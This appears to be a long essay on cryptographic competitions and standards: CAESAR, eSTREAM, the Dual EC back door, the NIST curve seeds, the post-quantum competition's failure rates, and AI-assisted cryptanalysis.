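Outsiders had particular reason to want explanations, because eight of the 17 committee members had designed or co-designed entries. Three of them, Hongjun Wu, Bart Preneel and Phillip Rogaway, had between them helped design three of the six ciphers chosen. This does not prove favouritism, since good cryptographers are likely to design good ciphers, and Wu also co-designed MORUS, which was not chosen. The committee may have barred members from voting on their own work, but the call for submissions contains no such rule, and without published reasons a sceptic has little to check.

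eSTREAM had the same conflict of interest, since De Cannière and Preneel had designed Trivium, one of its selected ciphers, and both sat on its committee. But anyone could read why the committee liked Trivium and see that workshop attendees had rated it highest of all, at 4.35. The committee's paragraph on F-FCSR-H was useful for the opposite reason, because it let readers see how thin the case for that cipher was. CAESAR's rule would have hidden both. Bernstein admitted that he could not prove that expert judgement works better than simply taking the fastest unbroken cipher. Even if it does, a committee could publish a few sentences on each decision, as eSTREAM's did, without giving probabilities or writing new analyses.

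### From the portfolios to everyday use

Salsa20, Bernstein's own entry in eSTREAM, has had the greatest practical influence, though indirectly. He recommended 20 rounds, but the committee selected a 12-round version as the best balance of speed and security. In 2012, Cid and colleagues reported that the best known attack reached eight rounds. Bernstein had by then published ChaCha, a variant that mixes the data more thoroughly in each round. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, approved ChaCha20 in 2016 for TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. Bernstein says he persuaded the people responsible to use 20 rounds instead of 12. Google's storage encryption for cheap Android phones uses the 12-round version. The cipher that came into wide use was therefore a close relative of one in the portfolio, and its users could rely only partly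 on the analysis of Salsa20.

Ascon reached users by a more official route, a NIST competition. Christoph Dobraunig, Maria Eichlseder, Florian Mendel and Martin Schläffer designed it as a sponge-like cipher, similar in structure to Keccak but with a state of 320 bits instead of 1,600. The competition sought algorithms for devices too small to run existing standards comfortably, and submissions closed in February 2019, the month CAESAR ended. NIST admitted 56 entries, cut them to 32 and then ten, and chose Ascon in February 2023. In a talk, NIST (2023) acknowledged that the ten finalists had not all received the same attention from cryptographers, and listed Ascon's place in the CAESAR portfolio among its features. Ascon had an early advantage in this respect because people had been trying to break it since 2014. NIST published the standard in August 2025 but still recommends AES for devices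 that can run it.

In both cases, a more influential organisation had to act before many people used the cipher. Researchers could persuade other experts that a design was promising, but they could not make manufacturers support it. Most of the other portfolio ciphers are still much less common than AES-GCM, which CAESAR set out to improve on.

### One winner or several

A portfolio reduces the number of people affected by any one break and gives them something to switch to. When F-FCSR-H was broken, seven other ciphers remained. But most people use only one cipher at a time, and a portfolio does not make that cipher any stronger. Suppose each of eight ciphers has an independent 2 per cent chance of a later break. The chance that at least one will break is 15 per cent, but someone who uses one of them faces a 2 per cent risk, the same as with a single winner of equal quality.

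The ciphers may not be equally good, however, because a committee that chooses several has to go further down its list. At the eSTREAM workshop, F-FCSR-H scored only 0.52, far behind Trivium. Had the committee picked a single cipher for small chips, it would very probably have chosen Trivium, and that choice would have survived. A portfolio also divides cryptanalysts' attention and leaves the choice to users, who usually know less than the committee.

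CAESAR avoided part of this problem by dividing its portfolio by use. A sensor manufacturer could start with Ascon, keep ACORN as a reserve, and ignore the other four ciphers. The result is closer to three small competitions than to eSTREAM's list of eight promising designs, and the second choices provide the backup that some people had wanted for AES.

The main reason to choose a single winner for a standard is that two devices can communicate only if they support the same cipher. A portfolio makes more sense while the designs are new and nobody depends on them yet, because researchers can keep testing several and drop those that fail. Ascon went through both stages. CAESAR recommended it alongside five other ciphers, and NIST made it a standard only after comparing it with new rivals for four more years.

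## Whether openness keeps out a planted weakness

The break of F-FCSR-H exposed an honest mistake. Public review is well suited to finding such mistakes, because critics have as good a chance of spotting them as the designers do. A saboteur, however, chooses the flaw and will prefer one that reviewers cannot prove is there. The best-documented example is Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006 without a competition.

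### How to predict Dual EC

Software uses generators like Dual EC to make keys, so anyone who can predict the output can work out the keys, however strong the cipher is. Dual EC relies on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. Adding *n* copies of a point Q gives another point, *n*Q. This is quick to compute, but on a well-chosen curve nobody knows a feasible way to find *n* from Q and *n*Q.

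The standard specified two points, P and Q. The generator holds a secret number *s*. At each step it computes *s*Q and outputs that point's first coordinate, leaving out 16 bits. It also computes *s*P, whose first coordinate becomes the next secret number.

Suppose that whoever chose the points first picked a number *d* and then set P = *d*Q. He can predict the generator as follows:

1. He takes one output and tries all 65,536 values of the missing 16 bits. One of them gives him the point *s*Q.
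2. He multiplies this point by *d*. If *s* is 7 and *d* is 5, for example, he turns 7Q into 35Q, which is the same point as 7P.
3. He now has *s*P, and its first coordinate is the next secret number. From it he can compute everything the generator will output, and the next output tells him which of his 65,536 guesses was right.

Someone who had picked both points at random would not know *d* and could not do any of this. The published points look the same in either case, and outsiders cannot compute *d*.

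### Warnings that changed nothing

The fullest account of how Dual EC became a standard is *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, an outside advisory body. The NSA had contributed the generator to a financial-industry standards committee on which NIST also had members, and NIST based its own standard on that committee's draft.

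Members learned in 2005 that the points could hide a back door, and in response they added a procedure for users to generate their own random points. But the standard recommended the NSA's points, and a product had to include them to pass NIST's tests. *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) said that apparently nobody had ever used the procedure.

In early 2006 researchers found a second problem, a slight statistical bias in the output. Leaving out more bits at each step would have removed the bias. It would also have made the back door impractical, because its owner would have had too many values to try. The NSA argued that no fix was necessary. NIST agreed and published the standard that June.

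In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly demonstrated how the back door in Dual EC would work. After Bruce Schneier wrote about it in *Wired*, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the algorithm. Bernstein counted 73 products with Dual EC that NIST approved between 2008 and 2013.

Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described an NSA programme called the SIGINT Enabling Project, with a budget of $275 million for 2012. It aimed to make commercial products exploitable by influencing their design, often covertly, and one of its goals was to "influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies". In September the *New York Times* reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness demonstrated in 2007. In December Reuters reported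 that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to switch to Dual EC. Within days of the *Times* report, NIST told people to stop using the generator, which it later removed from the standard.

Nobody outside the NSA has seen *d*, so the case against the agency is circumstantial, though very strong. Outsiders had identified both flaws before NIST published the standard. Openness had therefore helped people find the problems, but no rule required NIST to act on their findings.

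### The review of 2014

After the scandal, the advisory committee asked seven experts to examine how NIST makes its cryptographic standards. One of them, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, found that NIST had employed no experts in elliptic curves and had deferred to the NSA. The NSA had told NIST that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way. The NSA also wanted devices already using Dual EC, some of them in the Defense Department, to qualify under the new standard.

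NIST's staff told the experts that they had asked themselves whether they thought there was a back door, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. The second question is much easier for outsiders to answer, because it depends on the design and not on anyone's intentions. Felten added that including the NSA's points would have been a mistake even if the NSA had been completely honest, because the possibility of a back door put people off the standard. NIST could have removed that possibility by choosing new points at random in a public ceremony.

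The committee urged NIST to hire more cryptographers, to reject the NSA's advice when necessary, and to develop standards through open competitions "where appropriate". Another of the experts, Steven Lipner of Microsoft, called the AES and SHA-3 competitions examples of best practice. According to Threatpost, Ron Rivest, the designer of MD5, was most concerned about NIST's dependence on the NSA for expertise.

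NIST set out its new approach in NIST IR 7977, first drafted in February 2014 and completed in 2016. Its principles include transparency, openness, balance, integrity, technical merit and global acceptability. Kelsey described some practical changes, including that NIST would list NSA co-authors as authors, where it had sometimes put them in the acknowledgements. It would also publish and answer all formal comments on its drafts, and would not consider an algorithm designed by the NSA until the public had reviewed it. Kelsey asked whether such measures would prevent another Dual EC and answered that "mostly they're not enough". He expected more from independent expertise and from a staff that knew powerful organisations might try to sabotage its work.

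### Constants without an explanation

The two points in Dual EC are unexplained constants, which are numbers that designers publish as part of an algorithm without disclosing where they came from. Designers can avoid suspicion in two main ways. They can derive their constants from well-known numbers, as the NSA did for SHA-2, which uses the square and cube roots of small primes. Or they can make the design rigid, which means publishing their criteria and leaving themselves few free choices, for instance by taking the smallest number that meets them all. Bernstein chose 486,662, the main constant of his elliptic curve Curve25519, this way.

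Neither method removes all of the designer's freedom. A designer who starts from π still chooses it over other famous numbers, and also chooses how to write down its digits and which hash function to apply to them. In *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015), Bernstein and colleagues estimated how many curves a saboteur could try before publishing one with a respectable explanation. For the German Brainpool curves, whose constants came from π and *e*, plausible variations of the procedure would give the saboteur enough attempts to find a curve with a weakness that affects only one in a million. A more rigid procedure from Microsoft would still allow enough attempts to find a weakness that affects one curve in 100,000.

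Such a saboteur must already know of a weakness nobody else has discovered. These estimates measure how much freedom a procedure gives a saboteur, and are not evidence that anyone has used that freedom.

### The seeds of the NIST curves

The most widely used unexplained constants came from the NSA. In 2000 NIST recommended 15 elliptic curves for digital signatures, all generated by the NSA. The best known have the form *y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b*, with arithmetic done modulo a large prime, and differ in the prime and in *b*. The NSA obtained each *b* by running a 160-bit number called a seed through the hash function SHA-1. NIST published the seeds, so anyone could repeat the calculation, but the NSA did not say where the seeds came from.

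Hashing the seed prevented the NSA from picking a particular curve, because nobody can work backwards from a SHA-1 output to a seed, but the agency could still have tried one seed after another. If it had known of a secret weakness in one curve in a million, it would have needed about a million attempts to find a seed that produced one. Felten repeated this argument in 2014, and Bernstein traced it to an earlier warning by the cryptographer Michael Scott.

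A secret class of weak curves was plausible in the 1990s. Bernstein and Tanja Lange noted in *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography* that researchers had discovered two classes of weak curves in the years before the standards appeared. But Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, thought it implausible that a further class had escaped public researchers for more than 15 years. By 2026, it would have had to escape them for more than 25.

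In 2014, Bernstein asked Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician responsible for the seeds, about them. Solinas replied that he had hashed a joke but forgotten its wording. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes his recollection that it was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas died in 2023, and later that year Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, offered a bounty for the wording.

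In October 2026 a team at Anthropic used the company's AI model, Claude, to find the source of the seeds. Solinas had misremembered. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this with his own program, which starts drand48 with the date and time in seconds, takes 20 bytes as a seed, and moves on to the next 20 if the resulting curve is unsuitable. The seed of P-256, the most popular of the curves, is the 1,842nd in a run that began at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

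This leaves far less room for manipulation than a free choice of seed. Bernstein and Lange described a hypothetical attack that required the NSA to choose among about 2⁷⁰ seeds. There were only 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, so even if the NSA could have picked any of them as the starting time, and then any of the first 16 suitable seeds, it would have had about a billion (2³⁰) options. Valsorda concluded that this completely rules out the attack.

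It does not rule out the older scenario, however, because a billion options are a thousand times as many as someone would need to find a one-in-a-million weakness. The runs also produced 21 seeds that pass every known test, but the NSA published only ten of them, and nobody has explained why it skipped the others. One of the skipped seeds was the first suitable one in the run that led to P-256.

The innocent explanation is still much more likely. Starting a generator from the clock was a common way to get random-looking numbers, and a weakness affecting one curve in a million would have had to stay hidden through decades of research. Cook (2026) concluded in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that Solinas had acted in good faith. Valsorda now prefers the NIST curves to Curve25519, although algorithms that resist quantum computers will soon replace both.

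Few specialists had seriously worried about the curves, but the suspicion was common among the wider public, and Cook believed it had held back their adoption. Solinas could have prevented the suspicion in 1997 by writing down what he did. In 2014 Felten advised NIST to generate new curves by a public random process, which would also have ended the argument. NIST instead kept the old curves and in 2023 added several from outside the agency, including Curve25519.

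### A table that was not random

A Russian S-box had the opposite outcome. Russia's standard hash function, Streebog, and its standard block cipher, Kuznyechik, both use this 256-entry table. The designers published it without a derivation and indicated that they had found it by a random search for good properties.

In 2016 Alex Biryukov, Léo Perrin and Aleksei Udovenko showed that the table had a hidden structure, and in 2019 Perrin found a simpler description of it. There are several ways to divide the 256 possible bytes into regular groups, and the table turns the groups of one division into the groups of another. A random table has practically no chance of doing this, so the designers' account cannot be complete. Neither paper gave an attack that exploits the structure.

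The AES S-box has even more structure than the Russian one, but it worries people less because its designers published the formula. Undisclosed structure can be harmless or even protective, as it was in the DES S-boxes. Researchers who discover it years later still have to guess whether it is a weakness, and in the Russian case they also have reason to doubt what the designers told them.

### What a competition adds

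Competitions address this problem by making designers explain their choices at the start. Bernstein's rules for CAESAR went further than most by requiring each team to discuss how someone could hide a weakness in its cipher and to include the sentence "The designer/designers have not hidden any weaknesses in this cipher." A saboteur would readily sign this, but he would also have to invent a convincing reason for every design choice, and rival teams would gain from showing that one of his reasons was false.

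A competition also leaves a public record. When NIST tried to reconstruct the history of Dual EC, it had trouble finding old drafts, minutes and internal analyses. In the SHA-3 capacity dispute, by contrast, anyone could compare NIST's proposal with the winning design.

The greatest advantage of a competition may be that the organiser has alternatives. Felten observed that standards committees work by compromise and often accept a proposal that one determined member wants and the others think harmless. Dual EC got through this way, although the same standard contained three other generators that did the same job. In a competition, it would have had to beat them despite its biased output, two unexplained points and much lower speed.

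No one has publicly shown that any winner of the open competitions contains a planted weakness. This is only mild evidence that none does, since a successfully hidden weakness would also have gone unreported.

### Attackers nobody recognises

Bernstein doubts that these protections are enough. Even if organisers banned the NSA from a competition, it could secretly hire consultants to take part, and they could deny the connection. Cryptographers have also been reluctant to see the agency as an attacker. When researchers warned that the NSA could have searched for weak curves, one cryptographer, who later called himself naive, suggested that it might have searched for curves without a secret weakness.

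An attacker may not need to plant a weakness. If he secretly knows how to break an honest team's algorithm, he can encourage people to choose it. The required rationale and the declaration about hidden weaknesses would not reveal this, because the designers sincerely believe what they write.

Bernstein applied this argument to the competition for algorithms that resist quantum computers, which received 69 submissions in 2017. In 2022 he listed 17 of them that an attacker could break on a laptop. One was SIKE, which NIST was still considering for standardisation when researchers broke it. Bernstein thought the NSA must know how to break some of the others, and asked whether the agency had influenced NIST to select those. He sued NIST that year for records of its dealings with the NSA.

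NIST replies that the law requires it to consult the NSA, but that it makes the decisions itself. It also publishes its reasons, which outsiders can check against the public cryptanalysis. In 2022 the NSA announced that it would require two of the selected algorithms for classified US systems. That is good evidence against a mathematical weakness that other countries might also discover, because such a weakness would expose American secrets. It is no evidence against a back door like the one in Dual EC. The Defense Department used Dual EC too, and other countries could not exploit the back door as long as *d* stayed secret.

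Bernstein has shown that the NSA had a motive and an opportunity, but not that it acted on them. The same was true of Dual EC in 2007, when NIST dismissed the warning for lack of evidence. NIST told the 2014 reviewers that the public record did not include all of the NSA's comments on draft standards. If NIST applies its own lesson and asks what could go wrong instead of what it believes has happened, it would have to treat any unpublished NSA advice as a defect in the process, even if the advice is good.

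Users can protect themselves without knowing who the attackers are. When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real internet traffic in 2019, they combined it with an established method, so an attacker would have had to break both. SIKE turned out to provide no security, but the older method still protected the data. Combining methods works equally well against mistakes and sabotage, as long as the two methods do not fail together.

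### Simon and Speck

In 2013 the NSA published two families of block ciphers for small devices, Simon and Speck. From 2014 it tried to persuade the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, to adopt them. Researchers had not broken the full version of either. The ciphers also had little room for a back door like the one in Dual EC, because they consist of a few simple operations and have hardly any constants.

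But the NSA's original paper did not explain the design or report the agency's cryptanalysis. Delegates from several countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, feared that the NSA was promoting ciphers it knew how to break. The NSA later published some of its reasoning and withdrew the weaker versions. In 2018 ISO still declined to include either family in its main encryption standards, but approved them for radio-frequency identification tags.

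The opponents expected the NSA to show that its ciphers deserved trust, and did not have to demonstrate a weakness themselves. NIST should have applied the same rule to Dual EC. A standards body that follows this rule will sometimes reject a sound cipher, and how much that matters depends on the alternatives. Google had planned to use Speck on cheap Android phones on which AES was too slow. After objections, it dropped the plan in 2018 and based its storage encryption on ChaCha instead.

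## How much confidence years without a break can give

The winner of a competition may have a weakness that nobody has found yet, even if nobody planted one. Organisers wait a few years to reduce this risk, and how much waiting helps depends on how often weaknesses turn up after that.

### The odds for a survivor

Bernstein proposed a simple model in which *p*(*M*) is the chance that somebody publishes a break of a new algorithm within *M* months of its appearance. As *M* grows, *p*(*M*) rises towards *p*(∞), the chance that somebody ever publishes one. The model assumes that breaks of different algorithms are independent and, optimistically, that the public eventually finds every attack a real adversary would find.

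Suppose an organiser waits 36 months and then picks a winner at random from the unbroken candidates. A share 1 − *p*(36) of the candidates has survived, and a share *p*(∞) − *p*(36) is breakable but not yet broken. The chance that the winner is breakable is therefore

(*p*(∞) − *p*(36)) / (1 − *p*(36)).

In Bernstein's example, researchers break 100 of 1,000 proposals within three years and another ten over the next 12 years. At least ten of the 900 proposals that survive the first three years are therefore breakable, or about 1.1 per cent. The true figure may be higher, because researchers may break some of the other 890 after year 15. Bernstein pointed out that cryptographers worry about a 2⁻⁶⁴ probability that a user picks a weak key, but do not obviously worry about a 1 per cent chance that a competition picks a breakable winner.

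In this example the wait was still worthwhile, since it cut the known risk from 11 per cent to 1.1 per cent. But the organiser cannot know this when choosing. If 100 proposals had been broken late instead of ten, the survivors' risk would have been 11 per cent, and the first 36 months would have looked the same.

An algorithm that is publicly broken after ten years was breakable all along, so attackers could have been exploiting it in secret. Public researchers took 12 years to find collisions in MD5. In 2012, researchers discovered that the Flame malware had been exploiting MD5 since at least 2010, using an unpublished variant of the collision attack.

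Organisers also don't pick survivors at random, and choosing the fastest raises the risk if fast designs tend to be weaker. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 proposals are fast, and they account for 70 of the 100 early breaks and eight of the ten late ones. Eight of the 430 fast survivors are then breakable, or 1.9 per cent, compared with two of the 470 slow ones, or 0.4 per cent. If a competition has ten fast entries, the chance that all of them are broken early is about three in a billion, so a fast one almost always wins. The organiser's risk is therefore about 1.9 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent for a random choice among all the survivors.

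Those figures for fast and slow designs are invented, and nobody has collected the real ones. Bernstein acknowledged that fast designs might turn out to be safer, as the breaks in the AES competition would suggest, or that users might use the extra speed to run more rounds.

### Years or thought

Calendar time is a crude measure of confidence, because a cipher may have survived only because nobody attacked it. Daniel Brown, a cryptographer at BlackBerry, instead measures the amount of thought people spend on attacks. *Layering diverse cryptography to lower future secret attack risks* (Brown, 2021) uses a model in which an amount of thought *t* has a 1 − *e*^(−*At*) chance of producing a break, where *A* is the failure rate of the particular algorithm. If an algorithm fails on average once per 1,000 years of work, an attacker has a 9.5 per cent chance of breaking it with 100 years of work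 and a 63 per cent chance with 1,000. Brown estimates *A* from the amount of public thought the algorithm has already withstood.

In this model, the chance of breaking an algorithm approaches 100 per cent as people put more thought into attacking it, so every algorithm can eventually be broken. Bernstein objected in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023) that this makes the model hard to test, because a broken algorithm confirms it and an unbroken one can be explained as not having received enough thought.

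Brown replied that an attack can exist without anyone being able to find it. To exploit such an attack, an adversary would need something like a time machine to bring it back from the day of its discovery. Bernstein's *p*(∞) guards against even that adversary if one reads it as covering every attack that exists. Brown considered this a great precaution, but he was estimating the risk from people who have to find attacks themselves.

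Cryptographers usually conjecture that no feasible attack on an algorithm exists. Their failure to find one better supports the weaker claim that nobody will, which is enough for most users. Bernstein's objection still has force, though. If every algorithm has its own rate, the predictions can only be tested collectively, by checking whether algorithms that had withstood similar amounts of thought later failed about as often as predicted. That test requires a way to measure how much thought each algorithm has received.

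*How hard have we looked?* (2026), an analysis that AI models carried out under the supervision of the cryptographer Matthew Green, estimates how much research effort has gone into public-key cryptography. The models classified 2,877 pieces of research by about 3,240 people and estimated effort from the share of each person's publications on a topic. By this measure, the lattice problems behind most of the new standards have received about 1.7 times as much work as the elliptic-curve problem, which they overtook in 2019. The ratio ranges from 1.3 to 2.6 depending on the method, and publication shares may greatly overstate the time people spent. Engineers have relied on elliptic curves for much longer, so years of use and amount of research can rank the two problems differently.

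### What happened to 69 candidates

A large quantum computer could break the public-key methods that protect most internet traffic. In 2016 NIST called for replacements, and in 2017 it posted 69 complete submissions. Bernstein's 2023 study used those submissions to measure failure rates. He chose a prominent, fixed set of algorithms so that no one could suspect him of searching for a set with striking results.

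NIST required every entry to be at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, which it estimated would take 2¹⁴³ elementary operations on an ordinary computer. Bernstein counted an entry as broken if someone had publicly shown that its smallest proposed version fell short of that level for the kind of security its designers had claimed. If the literature left doubt, he counted the entry as unbroken.

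By the end of the first round, which lasted about 13 months, researchers had broken 21 entries. (One passage of the study gives 20, but its tables list 21.) In January 2019 NIST advanced 28 of the other 48, some of them in merged form. This is how they had fared by November 2023:

| Group | Entries | Broken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round entries | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken after round one | 48 | 12 | 25% |
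| Unbroken, and advanced by NIST | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken, but dropped by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

The second row gives the quantity in Bernstein's formula, measured for a wait of 13 months instead of 36. At least a quarter of the survivors were breakable. Researchers had demonstrated six of the 12 later attacks and estimated that the others would take between 2⁷⁰ and 2⁹⁷ steps.

A longer wait would have helped a great deal. Ten of the 12 later breaks were in print by the end of 2020, about three years after the entries were submitted. That left 38 unbroken entries, of which two, Rainbow and SIKE, were broken in 2022. About 5 per cent of the entries that survived three years are known to have been broken later, compared with 25 per cent of those that survived 13 months. Part of the drop arises only because attackers had less time to break the later group before the count ended.

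These rates do not apply to AES or SHA-3. The entries were public-key schemes, which need mathematical structure that attackers can exploit, and many relied on fairly new ideas. But even a rate of 5 per cent is far higher than most people would accept for an algorithm that protects their bank account.

The study's simplifications could bias the rates in either direction. It considers only the smallest version of each entry, which makes the field look weaker because a larger version sometimes withstood the attack. Bernstein also ignored later changes to the designs, so Picnic, a signature scheme, counts as broken although NIST advanced a repaired version, and qTESLA and MQDSS count as unbroken although researchers broke later versions of both. Giving doubtful cases the benefit of the doubt probably matters most, because 12 of the 28 entries that NIST advanced rely on lattices, and it is very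 uncertain how much computation the best lattice attacks need.

### Why NIST's choices did no better

NIST's specialists had a year to study the entries and said security mattered most to them, yet they kept ten of the 12 surviving entries that later failed. Bernstein calculated that random selection would have had less than a 1% chance of doing so badly.

That calculation overstates the case. It gives the probability that chance would produce at least ten failures among the 28 picks and no more than 12 among all 48, which is small partly because the total is low. Given 12 failures, a random choice of 28 entries would include at least ten of them about 4 per cent of the time. The failures were not independent either, as Bernstein acknowledged. One paper broke four entries that used the same kind of error-correcting code, and another broke a pair of closely related ones. Counting each group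 as a single entry leaves six failures among 24 picks and two among the 20 entries that NIST dropped. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

The data therefore do not show that NIST chose badly, but they also provide no evidence that it could identify the safer designs.

Bernstein suggested that NIST may have favoured speed and that faster designs may be weaker, which could explain the gap. It is hard to check whether NIST favoured speed, because it described the features it liked without saying how much weight it gave each, and it credited a few designs with "uniqueness and elegance". Of the 20 unbroken entries it dropped, it publicly called three too inefficient and did not explain why it dropped the other 17.

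The other explanation is that the dropped entries get less attention. A researcher gains more from breaking a candidate that might become a standard than from breaking one that has already lost, so the dropped entries may have just as many flaws that nobody has looked for. If attackers broke six more of them and none of NIST's picks, the failure rate for all 48 would rise to 37.5 per cent, slightly above the rate for the picks. This explanation is limited, though, because many of the dropped entries closely resemble ones that NIST kept. An attack illustrated on GeMSS, which NIST had advanced, applied equally to two related entries that NIST had dropped.

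### Rainbow and SIKE

Rainbow is a signature scheme from 2005 that relies on the difficulty of solving many quadratic equations at once. It reached the third round of NIST's competition as one of seven finalists. In early 2022, when the scheme was about 17 years old, Ward Beullens published an attack that found the secret key for its smallest version in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop.

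SIKE was broken even more suddenly. It was based on SIDH, a method from 2011, and its supporters advertised it as "a decade unscathed". In July 2022 NIST kept it for a fourth round, calling it attractive because its keys and encrypted messages were small. A few weeks later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it, and Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale independently found an attack. An improved version of the first attack took about ten minutes on a single processor core.

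The secret in SIKE is a map from one elliptic curve to another. Each user also publishes where their map sends certain points, so that two users can combine their secrets. The attackers used this information and a theorem published in 1997 to reconstruct the map. The attack does not seem to work on a similar, older system that does not publish such points.

The largest version of SIKE was supposed to take 2²⁵⁶ steps to break, and researchers soon broke it in 11 seconds. A larger security margin, such as extra rounds or longer keys, protects against attacks that improve gradually, but this attack was so fast that no practical key size would have helped.

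After eleven years without a break, many people trusted SIDH, though some experts had warned against it. Few mathematicians knew both the cryptography and the branch of geometry that the attack required. By Brown's measure of total effort, SIDH may have been tested much less than its age suggested, but nobody could have learned from such an estimate that the idea needed for the attack had already been published.

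### More targets than attackers

Bernstein doubted that competitions make each year without a break count for more, though they are meant to do so by concentrating attackers on the same problem. Only a limited number of people can find attacks and are willing to publish them, and a competition gives them dozens of designs that would not otherwise exist. Even if it may draw some of them away from other projects, the time available for each design could fall. He suspected that attacks often take years to appear because nobody gets round to looking for them, and less often because they require a long chain of discoveries.

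New designs can arrive faster than anyone can study them. According to *Cryptography by the Numbers*, NIST received 50 entries for an additional signature competition in 2023 and accepted 40. Within 30 hours, people had reported seven of them as insecure. Quick breaks like these are little help in judging entries that need months of work, such as HAWK. It was well advanced in NIST's evaluation when, as *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* explains, an AI-discovered attack roughly halved its bits of security.

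The usual reply is that organisers narrow the field, so that the remaining candidates get more attention. The timetable of the post-quantum competition gives an idea of how much more. Imagine a fixed group of attackers who work on nothing else and divide their time equally among the candidates:

| Round | Length | Candidates | Group's time per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13 months | 69 | 6 days |
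| Second | 18 months | 26 | 3 weeks |
| Third | 24 months | 15 | 7 weeks |

A candidate that lasted all three rounds would have had about 11 weeks of the group's time, 13 times as much as one that NIST dropped after the first. Narrowing the field therefore allows more scrutiny of the remaining candidates, but the organiser has to make the largest cut with the least evidence. Narrowing also helps only with the designs that attackers choose to study. F-FCSR-H, which eSTREAM had not singled out for special study, reached the final portfolio with a flaw that took seconds to exploit.

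Bernstein proposed keeping the security goals simple, recording which lines of attack experts consider unexplored, and extending the competition until new attacks stop appearing. Recording unexplored attacks takes little effort and would have been useful for SIKE, because it replaces a general lack of results with a list of things that nobody has tried. Extending the competition has a bigger drawback, because users must keep relying on older algorithms in the meantime.

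He also thought that academic incentives discourage caution. Requiring every cipher to have twice as many rounds as it seems to need would prevent most breaks, but it would also make attacks harder to publish, which gives researchers a reason to oppose it.

### The standards that remain

In 2024 NIST issued three post-quantum standards. ML-KEM, formerly called Kyber, lets two parties agree on a secret key. ML-DSA (Dilithium) and SLH-DSA (SPHINCS+) are used for digital signatures. NIST is preparing another signature standard, FN-DSA, based on Falcon. In 2025 it chose HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. No one has broken any of the five, but ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FN-DSA all rely on structured lattices, so one discovery could affect all three.

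For a long time there was little evidence about how well such schemes withstand quantum attacks. None of the 33 breaks in Bernstein's study used a quantum algorithm, although quantum computers were the reason for the competition. He suspected that NIST's rules were partly responsible. An attacker could defeat an entry with an attack that took fewer than about 2¹²⁸ steps on an ordinary computer or about 2⁶⁴ on a quantum computer, and for almost every entry the known attacks were closer to the first threshold. In 2020, researchers who had found a faster lattice algorithm estimated that a quantum version would beat earlier quantum attacks at sizes used in practice, but said this did not affect the entries' official security levels. The first detailed analysis of such a quantum attack did not appear until 2023.

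In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for structured lattices that one of its AI models had found. The algorithm is quasi-polynomial, so its running time grows with lattice size far more slowly than cryptographers had believed possible. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised users of the three lattice standards to do nothing for now. The algorithm has an advantage only on lattices of extremely large degree, a measure of size, and the standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. Aaronson (2026) was more pessimistic in *Now It Can Be Told*, writing that the underlying problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", although he too expected the algorithm to be impractical even on a large quantum computer.

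Ryan and Aaronson can both be right, because Ryan was judging the systems people use and Aaronson was judging the assumption that supports them. The standards are unbroken by the usual definition, and NIST said in early December that it remained confident in them. But one reason for that confidence had been that nobody knew of a quantum attack much better than the non-quantum ones, and that now looks partly due to how few people had searched for one.

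### Layering old and new methods

Users can also guard against a late break by combining two methods, as Google and Cloudflare did with SIKE. Each method produces a secret, and the software mixes the two into one key. Today's browsers usually run ML-KEM alongside an elliptic-curve method.

If the two methods fail independently, their risks multiply, so two algorithms that each have a 5 per cent chance of failing have a 0.25 per cent chance of both failing. Years of further study might not reduce the risk of either one alone by as much. Brown argued that layering is especially valuable for data that must stay secret for decades, because future attackers will have had longer to look for weaknesses. Somebody can record an encrypted message now and decrypt it decades later. He estimated that the added security justified layering for highly sensitive data.

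Layering often adds little computation. By Bernstein's figures, a cheap server processor from 2015 can perform more than 125,000 operations a second with X25519, a common elliptic-curve method. But layering requires more code, which gives programmers more chances to make mistakes.

The multiplication is valid only if the two methods do not share a weakness. An elliptic-curve method protects users if someone breaks ML-KEM on an ordinary computer, as happened to SIKE, but not if the attacker has a large quantum computer. Combining ML-KEM with ML-DSA would not help either, because ML-DSA is for signatures rather than key agreement, and both rely on lattices. For secrets that must stay safe after quantum computers arrive, a better partner for ML-KEM is a post-quantum method from another family, such as HQC.

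## When AI systems do the cryptanalysis

Until 2026, an unbroken cipher was one that people had failed to break. AI systems now attack ciphers too, and they have defeated designs including HAWK, a signature scheme that had passed two rounds of review in NIST's additional signature competition.

### The symmetry in HAWK

HAWK, a signature scheme from 2022, signs quickly, produces signatures of only 555 bytes, and needs only whole-number arithmetic. In May 2026 NIST advanced it to the third round with eight other candidates, none of them based on lattices. NIST also asked for more analysis of the mathematical problem that HAWK's security depends on, in the particular number system HAWK uses, according to a passage quoted in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026).

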